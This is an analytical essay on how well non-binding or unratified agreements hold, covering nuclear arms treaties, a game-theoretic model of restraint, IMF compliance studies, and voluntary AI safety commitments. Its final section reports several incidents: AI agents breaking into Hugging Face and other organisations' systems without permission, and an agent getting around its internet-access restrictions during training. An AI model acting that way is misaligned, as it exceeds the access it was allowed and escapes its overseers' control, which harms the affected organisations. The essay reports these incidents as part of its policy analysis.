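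START II was abandoned more than nine years after it was signed, and neither side carried out its main ban in that time. In the late 1990s, Congress barred the Pentagon from reducing forces below the higher START I levels until START II took effect. Similarly, the one SALT II ceiling that the Soviet Union never met would have required it to make cuts. A state that freezes its forces can end the freeze if the other side never ratifies, but weapons it has destroyed are expensive to replace.

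### New START since February 2026

Even before New START expired, its limits depended partly on informal restraint. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (Isachenkov, 2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps.

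On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump at first called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump rejected an extension. He called New START "badly negotiated", claimed that it "is being grossly violated" and asked for a new treaty (Sasipornkarn 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

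Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits anyway, but "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He thought Washington was in no hurry to do so. His statement resembles those of 1977, except that only Moscow has made the promise.

Axios reported in February that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal deal lasting at least six months. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed that the negotiators had discussed arms control but said any extension would have to be formal. Liang and colleagues report that Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no such agreement and that the matter was "still in the President's hands". His colleague Thomas DiNanno said the United States could expand its forces "if directed by the President", according to the Arms Control Association's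 *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, urged the Senate to take up Putin's offer because Russia could load spare warheads onto its missiles faster than the United States could. Shultz had made a similar argument for SALT II in 1985. Officials who want larger forces point to China, which is expanding its arsenal and was not bound by New START. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours a modest increase for this reason in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026).

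The United States may have held back so far more because an expansion takes time and money than because it decided to observe the limits. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen missile tubes that the navy had closed on its submarines, but the navy could do the work only as each submarine returned to port. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that adding warheads could compete for resources with the programme to replace ageing weapons.

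By August Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, was complaining that the United States had left itself free to exceed the limits and was ready to do so "at any moment", according to the Russian news agency Interfax. His wording implies that Russia did not think the United States had exceeded them yet. TASS's *Russia open to dialogue on stabilizing strategic stability* reports that he also blamed the United States for rejecting voluntary restraint.

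Diplomacy has made little progress since. Putin said on 1 October he was ready to return to talks, but on 20 October the Russian newspaper Vedomosti quoted Ryabkov as saying there was no bilateral dialogue. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November but set no timetable for their promised dialogue on nuclear risks and announced no arms control talks. Putin added that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

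Outsiders would struggle to confirm that either side remains within the limits. SALT II limited launchers, which satellites can see, but New START also limited warheads, and satellites cannot see how many a missile carries inside its nose cone. Inspectors used to check that directly, on up to 18 visits a year. Without them, a government that suspects the other of adding warheads has to rely on intelligence estimates, which neither side can easily prove or disprove.

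### The cases side by side

The table counts only observance without legal force. For the test ban, the count starts with the American signature in 1996, although the testing moratorium began earlier.

| Agreement | How long observance lasted | Who backed it | How the sides checked it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1977 to May 1986 | Carter, Reagan and Soviet leaders | Satellites; a standing commission | Reagan withdrew the American promise |
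| 150-kiloton limit on tests | 1976 to December 1990 | Four American presidents and Soviet leaders | Distant seismic stations; joint measurements in 1988 | The treaties entered into force |
| SALT II | June 1979 to November 1986, for the main MIRV ceilings | Carter; Reagan reluctantly; allies and many in Congress | Satellites, missile-test data; a standing commission | Charges of Soviet cheating and the rising cost of staying within the limits |
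| START II | No observance of the main ban | Both legislatures, on different terms | Its own verification system never began | Russia dropped it after the United States left the ABM Treaty |
| CTBT | September 1996 to the present, by the United States | Presidents of both parties, weapons laboratories and foreign partners | The global monitoring network and national sensors | Continuing, but under threat since 2025 |
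| New START | February 2026 to at least August, on Russia's account | Russia, conditionally; the United States made no promise | National intelligence; no inspections | No announced breach by late November 2026 |

As with SALT II and the testing moratorium, rivals kept to the SALT I and 150-kiloton limits for years when these had no legal force, in each case because both governments preferred the other's restraint to the freedom to build or test more. Most of these limits also required states to maintain the status quo or to retire old weapons as they deployed new ones. Unlike New START, the SALT limits had a successor treaty under negotiation for most of the period, which gave each side a reason to wait.

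Six cases are too few to show how much each of these conditions matters. The cases are also well known, partly because the restraint was surprising or the collapse was public, and a treaty that its signatories quietly ignored would be less likely to be included. This selection probably makes unratified agreements look more durable than they are. The cases are not independent either. Washington and Moscow took part in all of them, Reagan dropped the SALT I and SALT II limits in a single announcement, and the dispute over missile defence that ended START II also delayed the Senate's hearings on the test ban.

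## What models and statistical studies say about promises without ratification

Governments sometimes prefer a promise without legal force, as Washington and Moscow did in 1977 when each issued its own statement about the expiring SALT I limits. Political scientists have asked why states make such promises, when keeping them is in a state's interest, and whether ratification would make them stronger. The best statistical evidence comes from finance, where researchers can compare more than a hundred countries, whereas most of the nuclear cases involve the same two countries.

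### Why governments choose informal agreements

Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains that governments can reach an informal agreement more quickly and quietly than a treaty, change or abandon it more easily, and avoid needing a legislature's approval. He considers such agreements the most common form of international cooperation. Some have settled very serious matters. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States let Moscow know that it expected to remove its missiles from Turkey, but kept this concession secret.

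Ratification can be an obstacle even when a president lobbies hard. One of the treaties that returned the Panama Canal to Panama passed the Senate in 1978 by a single vote, and only after significant amendments. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, remarked that the treaty, unlike the canal, had no constituency.

In 1972 Congress required presidents to report executive agreements, which are binding international agreements made without the Senate's consent. According to Lipson, the Senate never had a majority for requiring a vote on them. The reporting rule did not cover promises without legal force. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway argue that the United States increasingly relies on such promises, often for important matters, and that the executive branch long kept no central record of them. Without a full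 record, researchers cannot work out how often governments keep such promises.

Informal promises also have a drawback. A government that joins a treaty stakes its reputation on a public and fairly precise promise. An informal promise is vaguer and less visible, so breaking it does less damage to the government's reputation, and a foreign partner has less reason to rely on it.

Reagan's promise on SALT II was vague. The State Department announced on 4 March 1981 that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union reciprocated, but officials argued for another year before Reagan said so himself. Even then, Lipson notes, he did not say which parts of the treaty the United States would observe. This vagueness let him criticise SALT II while staying within its limits, and made it easy for him to add conditions in 1985 that the treaty did not contain.

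### The case for arms control without agreements

Kenneth Adelman, who ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Reagan, wanted governments to use informal restraint deliberately. He made his case in the agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), an essay he drafted that October. He thought that treaties took too long and that American elections kept interrupting them. Five presidents had dealt with Brezhnev during the first decade and a half of talks on long-range weapons, and in each of the last three elections the challenger had opposed the incumbent's approach to arms control.

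Adelman proposed that each side adopt its own measures to reduce weapons and make a first strike less tempting. The two governments would consult each other but would not necessarily sign anything. He cited their existing policies on the SALT limits and the 150-kiloton testing limit as examples. He also pointed out that restraint by one country had sometimes led to a treaty. The United States renounced nuclear weapons in space in 1962, five years before the Outer Space Treaty, and renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention that banned them.

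Adelman expected conservatives to object that only the United States would show restraint, and liberals to suspect a plan to end arms control. He told the liberals that informal restraint would supplement treaties, not replace them. He thought its greatest weakness was that it was too dull for anyone ever to organise a parade for it.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books soon raised a harsher objection. Adelman had spent most of his essay on the obstacles to treaties, such as the difficulty of verification and the differences between American and Soviet forces, but then treated these obstacles as if they disappeared when nobody signed anything. The reviewer asked why two governments that could settle on parallel policies by talking could not sign an agreement on the same terms.

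The extension of SALT I suggests one answer, since an informal promise did not have to go through Congress. The reviewer was right that informality does not help verification, and it can worsen disputes over terms. Adelman complained that SALT II's rule on new missile types had led to endless doubts about the Soviet SS-25. Without the treaty, however, the two sides would not have had even its 5 per cent test for deciding whether a missile was new.

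His best examples of arms control without agreements also depended on earlier negotiations. The two governments could state their intentions about SALT and the 150-kiloton limit in a few words because diplomats had spent years agreeing on what to count and how. In these cases, informal restraint preserved limits that had already been negotiated, so they are weaker evidence that states can do without a negotiated text. A few years later, when both sides were cutting forces outside any agreement, Matthew Bunn still argued in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth* that formal arms control was needed.

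### Bargaining with a legislature

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and also with legislators and interest groups at home, and needs terms that both sides will accept. If few possible deals would pass at home, the leader may win concessions abroad by pointing this out, but the talks are also more likely to fail. A non-binding promise spares the leader a ratification vote, but legislators can still constrain policy, as Congress did when it used its control of spending to hold Reagan near the SALT II ceilings.

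Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that hawkish presidents win ratification of arms control treaties more easily than dovish ones. A common explanation is that a hawk's support reassures senators who fear a bad bargain, because a president who distrusts the adversary is unlikely to accept one just to have a deal. The Senate's record is broadly consistent with this, since it approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles and George H. W. Bush's testing protocols but rejected the test ban under Clinton. However, the treaties also differed in content, and the Senate approved New START under Obama.

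Hawkish leaders may have an easier time getting arms control treaties ratified, but they are often less interested in doing so. Reagan was probably better placed than Carter to get SALT II through the Senate, but he did not try because he thought it was a bad treaty.

### A repeated game of restraint

No court enforces an informal promise between rivals, so each side keeps it only while it expects to gain more from restraint than from cheating. A simple repeated game shows when that is the case.

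In every period, two states each decide whether to hold back or arm. Each gets *R* if both hold back and *P* if both arm. If one secretly arms while the other holds back, the state that arms gets *T* and the other gets less than *P*. *T* is larger than *R*, which is larger than *P*. If they played only once, each would do better by arming, whatever the other did, so both would arm even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming.

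When the game repeats, a state that cheats today risks losing the other state's restraint later. It discounts that loss, because states value a payoff next period at only a fraction *d* of the same payoff now. There is also a chance *q* in each period that a new government will end the arrangement for reasons of its own, after which both states arm. Each further period of restraint is therefore worth *b* = *d*(1 − *q*) times as much as the one before.

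Suppose a state that cheats goes unpunished for *k* periods, after which the other side arms permanently. Payoffs are easiest to measure as gains over *P*, the payoff a state gets once the arrangement has ended.

- Restraint brings *R* − *P* in every period while the arrangement lasts. With discounting, this adds up to (*R* − *P*)/(1 − *b*).
- Cheating brings *T* − *P* for *k* periods and nothing more after that. This adds up to (*T* − *P*)(1 − *b*ᵏ)/(1 − *b*).

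Restraint pays if it is worth at least as much as cheating. Cancelling 1 − *b* from both sides leaves *R* − *P* ≥ (*T* − *P*)(1 − *b*ᵏ), which rearranges to:

*b*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The numbers below are only an illustration, since nobody has measured these payoffs for a real arms agreement. If *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *d* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, then *b* is 0.81 and *b*ᵏ must be at least 0.50.

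| Periods before punishment | *b*ᵏ | Value of cheating | Value of restraint | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 4.00 | 10.53 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.66 | 7.24 | 10.53 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.53 | 9.86 | 10.53 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.43 | 11.99 | 10.53 | No |

In the model, two states can maintain restraint with a delay of three periods in detecting and punishing cheating, but not four. They could tolerate a delay of six periods if there were no chance of a new government ending the arrangement, but only two if that chance were 0.2 in each period. If it were above about 0.44, restraint would fail even if punishment came in the next period. A government that expects the promise to collapse soon anyway has little to lose by breaking it first, so states with unstable politics need faster detection.

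The size of the temptation matters just as much. American and Russian officials might fail to detect a very small nuclear test for many years, but if such tests have little military use, as several experts have argued, *T* is only slightly above *R*. With *T* at 3.2 and everything else unchanged, restraint survives a detection delay of eleven periods. Paul Robinson's warning to the Senate in 1999 amounts to a claim that *T* is much higher than this, so the disagreement is more about what weapon designers can learn from small tests than about whether seismometers can detect them.

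Even a promise worth keeping will probably end eventually. If the chance of a hostile new government is *q* in each period, the promise lasts 1/*q* periods on average. If *q* is 0.1, it lasts ten periods on average and has roughly even odds of ending within seven.

### How well the game fits the nuclear cases

The falling value of restraint is a better explanation for the end of SALT II than a change of government, since Reagan observed the treaty's limits for years before abandoning them himself. By then, staying within the limits meant giving up useful submarines. In the example, lowering *R* from 3 to 2 reduces the delay that restraint can survive from three periods to one. Reagan also believed that Moscow was already cheating, which would have made him value restraint even less.

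The testing moratorium has lasted through six changes of president since Congress imposed it in 1992. If each new president had a 10 per cent chance of ending it, the chance of it surviving all six would be 53 per cent. At 20 per cent it would be 26 per cent, and at 50 per cent it would be less than 2 per cent. It is therefore unlikely that each new president had an even chance of ending the moratorium, but six cases are too few to show whether the promise is fairly safe or has been lucky. The calculation also assumes that all six presidents were equally likely to end it, although only one of them has ordered new tests.

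The game describes what happens after a breach less well, because in it one breach ends restraint permanently. After the United States exceeded a SALT II ceiling, the Soviet government did not renounce the treaty at once, and American forces stayed close to the limits. The United States also did not resume nuclear testing when France and China tested in the mid-1990s.

Governments have good reason to respond more mildly than the states in the model, because they often cannot be sure what the other side has done. A state that retaliated permanently against every suspected breach would eventually destroy an agreement that its partner had kept. However, milder punishment is also less likely to deter real cheating.

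A simpler explanation for the American response in the 1990s may be that the government did not want to test. If a government has no wish to test, *T* is no higher than *R*, and it will hold back whatever others do. Its restraint would then be no evidence of how strong its promise was. The same doubt applies to research on all kinds of treaties.

### Easy promises and demanding ones

By the early 1990s, many scholars had concluded that states generally comply with their treaties and seldom need the threat of punishment to do so. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two leading members of this school, attributed most breaches to unclear terms, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, more openness and practical help.

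Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that high compliance rates can mislead because states choose which treaties to make. They compared the problem to judging school orchestras by counting their mistakes at concerts. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals can play just as accurately by switching to easier music, so a school board member who counts only mistakes could wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, a high rate of compliance may mean only that governments rarely promise anything difficult.

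Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They used a model of trade to show why depth matters. Without a treaty, the two countries in the model would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

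Downs and colleagues then turned to American arms agreements since 1945 and judged both SALT agreements to be shallow. SALT I froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. SALT II let MIRVed land-based missiles increase by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985. This figure matches the 1979 declarations, in which the two countries together reported 1,158 launchers for such missiles, against a combined ceiling of 1,640. Downs and colleagues estimated that the number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

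The history of SALT II supports their argument. The Soviet Union never met the one ceiling that required cuts, though none were due until the treaty took effect. The ceiling of 1,320 did not constrain either side in 1979, and American observance ended soon after it began to constrain the United States. So an agreement can become deeper without any change to its text.

The argument's weak point is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues admit that their measure is crude, and suggest using either the situation at signature or the trend before it as a baseline. A ceiling well above current forces looks shallow against the first baseline, but it may still prevent a larger build-up. American estimates of Soviet forces without SALT II differed widely, which shows how uncertain such comparisons are.

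The effects of later treaties are hard to judge for a different reason. START I cut the strategic delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent, and it had no special mechanism for punishing violations. But the political system that had built the Soviet weapons was disappearing, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaty.

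A treaty with full legal force can also fail if it demands a lot. The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s, which limited the fleets of the main naval powers, was unusually ambitious, and its parties broke it often. The United States was allowed to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* each displaced nearly 36,000. Japan broke the rules more seriously and often in secret. Ratification was not enough to prevent these breaches, because the parties were tempted to build larger ships and there was no effective response when they did.

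### The dispute over the IMF

The best-known statistical argument about selection concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, but no court or fine enforces the promise. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that governments accept Article VIII to reassure investors, who would notice a violation. She found that members that had accepted it were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions than members that had not.

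*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein 2005) examined the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, and found that much of the change in behaviour came before countries accepted the article. Countries that had accepted it restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for the others. But among countries that later accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before acceptance. By then, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already accepted.

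The Fund's practice helps explain this. Its officials usually encouraged a country to remove its restrictions before urging it to accept the article. A country's acceptance might therefore show that it had already changed its policy.

Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as economic growth or foreign reserves, but not directly for a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein tried to deal with this by estimating three equations together. One describes the decision to accept Article VIII, and the other two describe the use of restrictions, one for countries that had accepted and one for countries that had not. Each equation has an error term for everything the data leave out. If the error terms are correlated, something unmeasured affects both the decision to accept and the later use of restrictions.

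Among countries that had accepted, she estimated the correlation at −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. Governments that were more likely to accept for unmeasured reasons were therefore less likely to restrict payments, and an ordinary regression would wrongly attribute the difference to the treaty. For the remaining countries the estimate was −0.34, which could be due to chance. She concluded that the legal commitment did little to constrain governments beyond the effect of the conditions that led them to make it.

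Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein in the same issue, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They accepted that selection was a real problem, but argued that a treaty can attract states already inclined to comply and still affect what they do later. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. When they instead compared countries that were similar before acceptance, they found a sizeable effect, close to the one Simmons had reported.

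Their logical point is sound, because evidence of selection does not show that the treaty has no effect. But comparing similar countries works only if they are also similar in ways nobody measured, so each side has to make an assumption about those factors that it cannot test with the data. The effect could therefore be anywhere from almost none to something close to Simmons's original estimate.

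### What this implies for unratified arms treaties

Neither IMF study tests a promise without legal force. Von Stein writes of states "signing" Article VIII, but a country that accepts it is bound at once and cannot formally withdraw. The studies are relevant because they estimate how much a legal commitment adds to compliance. If it adds almost nothing, a treaty that stalls before ratification loses little practical force, but if Simmons and Hopkins are right, an unratified treaty lacks something that would have helped keep states in compliance.

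The nuclear powers that signed the test ban had stopped testing beforehand, much as restrictions fell before countries accepted Article VIII. The treaty might merely have recorded decisions that governments had already made.

Another possibility is that governments changed course because they expected a treaty. Von Stein rejected this explanation for the IMF, partly because countries became somewhat more likely to restrict payments again after they had accepted the article. She reasoned that a government that had removed its restrictions to build a reputation would not have given up that reputation so soon. The test ban differs because none of the five recognised nuclear powers has announced a test since signing. The American law of 1992 was also written in expectation of an international ban, so the expected treaty probably did influence behaviour in this case, before it bound anyone.

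Russia is a rare case of a country that can be studied before, during and after ratification. It ratified the test ban in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, and it has announced no nuclear test since signing. Ratification therefore made no visible difference, which favours von Stein's side of the argument. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty has never been in force, and because the United States says that Russia conducted secret tests while it was still a ratifying state.

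## What has happened to non-binding AI commitments

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made many public promises about advanced AI, almost all of them without legal force. Joe Biden's administration sponsored or joined most of the early ones. Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. Trump has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

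The early promises therefore lost the president who had backed them, and their fate gives some evidence of whether such promises can survive that loss. The evidence covers only a short period, since most of the promises are less than three years old, whereas the SALT I limits held for more than eight years after they expired. The table shows the status of the promises in early December 2026.

| Promise | Who made it | Who can end it | Result so far |
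|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The United States and 57 other states | Each state, for itself | Apparently not renounced, but Washington declined a later text |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by 2024 | Each company, for itself | Partly kept |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reworded in February 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies in all | Each company, for itself | Kept by some, late or ignored by others |
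| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | The United States, among others | The president, by notice | Signed but not ratified |
| Human control over nuclear use, 2024 | Biden and Xi Jinping | Either government | No known breach; never tested |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Trump and Xi | Either government | Too new to judge |
| White House accord, 2026 | Trump and six companies | Each company, for itself | First deadlines fall on 31 December |

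### A signed treaty and a declaration on military AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, which is not a member, helped negotiate the text and signed it that day. The convention requires governments to make sure their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It gives them more choice over how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. It enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by member states, so no single country can block it, whereas any one of 44 countries can block the CTBT.

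The United States has not ratified the convention and is unlikely to do so under Trump. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. His remarks there covered "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). This general position is weaker evidence of an intention not to join than Condoleezza Rice's 2005 answer about the test ban, which named the treaty.

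The United States probably still has a signatory's duty not to defeat the convention's purpose, unless the administration has formally disavowed the signature. The duty requires very little here, because the convention mostly obliges governments to adopt laws and procedures, and a state that lacks them can adopt them when it ratifies. On Curtis Bradley's narrow reading of the duty, it is hard to think of an American act that would breach it.

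The declaration on military AI never had legal force. The State Department launched it in February 2023, and by late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States but not China or Russia. They promised to test military AI systems properly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

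Trump's administration does not appear to have renounced the 2023 declaration. But Reuters reported in February 2026 that the United States and China had both declined to join 35 other countries in endorsing a new set of principles at a summit on military AI in Spain. Nobody outside a country's armed forces can easily tell whether they follow the 2023 declaration, so a country that endorsed it may have stopped following it without saying so.

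### Human control of weapons, from Lima to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to want to give that decision to a machine. It also had support in Washington beyond the president. The defence authorization act that became law the following month states a similar principle as American policy.

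In November 2026 Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding at a summit in Shenzhen, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television after he returned. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the same interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not.

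No written text settles which version the leaders meant. VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any statement released after the talks. In China's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

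Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds is still "involved", so an army could satisfy Bessent's wording while leaving most of the judgement to software.

The idea of human control outlasted Biden's presidency, but Bessent presented the 2026 understanding as an achievement of Trump's trip, and nothing he said suggests that Trump felt bound by what Biden had agreed. The understanding is also broader and vaguer than the 2024 statement. It covers many decisions and rests on one American official's description, whereas the 2024 statement covered one decision that both governments had described in writing.

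### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but do not seem to have held another before he left office. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Washington in September 2026, and the White House said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. The two leaders also agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

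In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel for these alerts or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

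Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. But the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, so they met the November date only if the summit counts as a session.

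Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The dialogue has continued despite that dispute so far, perhaps because it requires so little of both sides. It also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". A serious AI incident that one government would prefer to keep secret would be a harder test, since the channel works only if that government chooses to use it.

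### What companies promised Biden

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House, and nine more had joined a year later. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The other promises covered reporting vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated content, publishing what models can and cannot do, researching social risks, and using AI to address social problems.

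The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. The promises did not depend on who was president, so Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not formally affect them. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed them from its website. Anthropic then said that it was still committed to them and would make this clearer on the site. Even if a company keeps its promises, removing them from its website can make it harder for outsiders to hold it to account.

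The most detailed study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They turned the eight promises into a rubric and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

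These figures measure disclosure better than conduct. A company that guards its weights carefully may score zero because it describes few of its defences, so as not to help attackers. Another may score well by publishing an excellent policy that it then neglects. Some of the promises also fit companies that build the largest models better than those that mainly build products on top of them. The selection problem from the dispute over the IMF applies to this study too, since OpenAI might have tested its models before release even without the promise.

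### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would define the threshold at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below it. If it could not, it would not develop or deploy the model.

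By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that signed had published frameworks, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some were late. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for a final version that spring, and released one in August. Such failures were easy to see because the Seoul text set a deadline, unlike failures to keep most of the 2023 promises.

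Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices in other companies' frameworks. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, and without those thresholds the promise not to develop a dangerous model means little. The criteria demand more than the Seoul text did, and the study assessed documents, not what engineers did, so the low scores do not mean that the companies broke most of their promises.

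The governments behind the summits have also changed their emphasis. The declaration from the first summit, held in Britain in 2023, concentrated on safety, while the 2026 New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk. Although the Seoul commitments have lost some of their original backing, the frameworks they called for may no longer need the summits, because a California law now requires the largest developers to publish them and the European Union's code of practice for advanced models calls for something similar.

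### Anthropic's pledge and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It removed that promise in a rewrite of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company also added regular reports on its models' risks and a published plan of its safety goals.

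Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic's pledge did not depend on its rivals' behaviour, unlike restraint in the repeated game.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of the new policy, was concerned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, under which a company would stop if it could not keep risks below its own thresholds, whatever its competitors were doing. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, although the Seoul text let each company set the thresholds itself.

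The pledge had never forced a full halt to training, so removing it had no immediate visible effect. Within months, both Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, stopped some of their work. In July, during a security test, a large number of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' systems without permission, in four cases listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

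OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that companies can stop when they want to, even without a pledge like the one Anthropic had dropped. They are weaker evidence that the pledge was unnecessary, because each followed an embarrassing failure, and the summer pauses covered only part of the companies' work and lasted a few weeks. No company has yet publicly faced the harder situation that Anthropic's original pledge was meant for, in which a company would stop before any accident, for as long as the safety work took, while its competitors continued.

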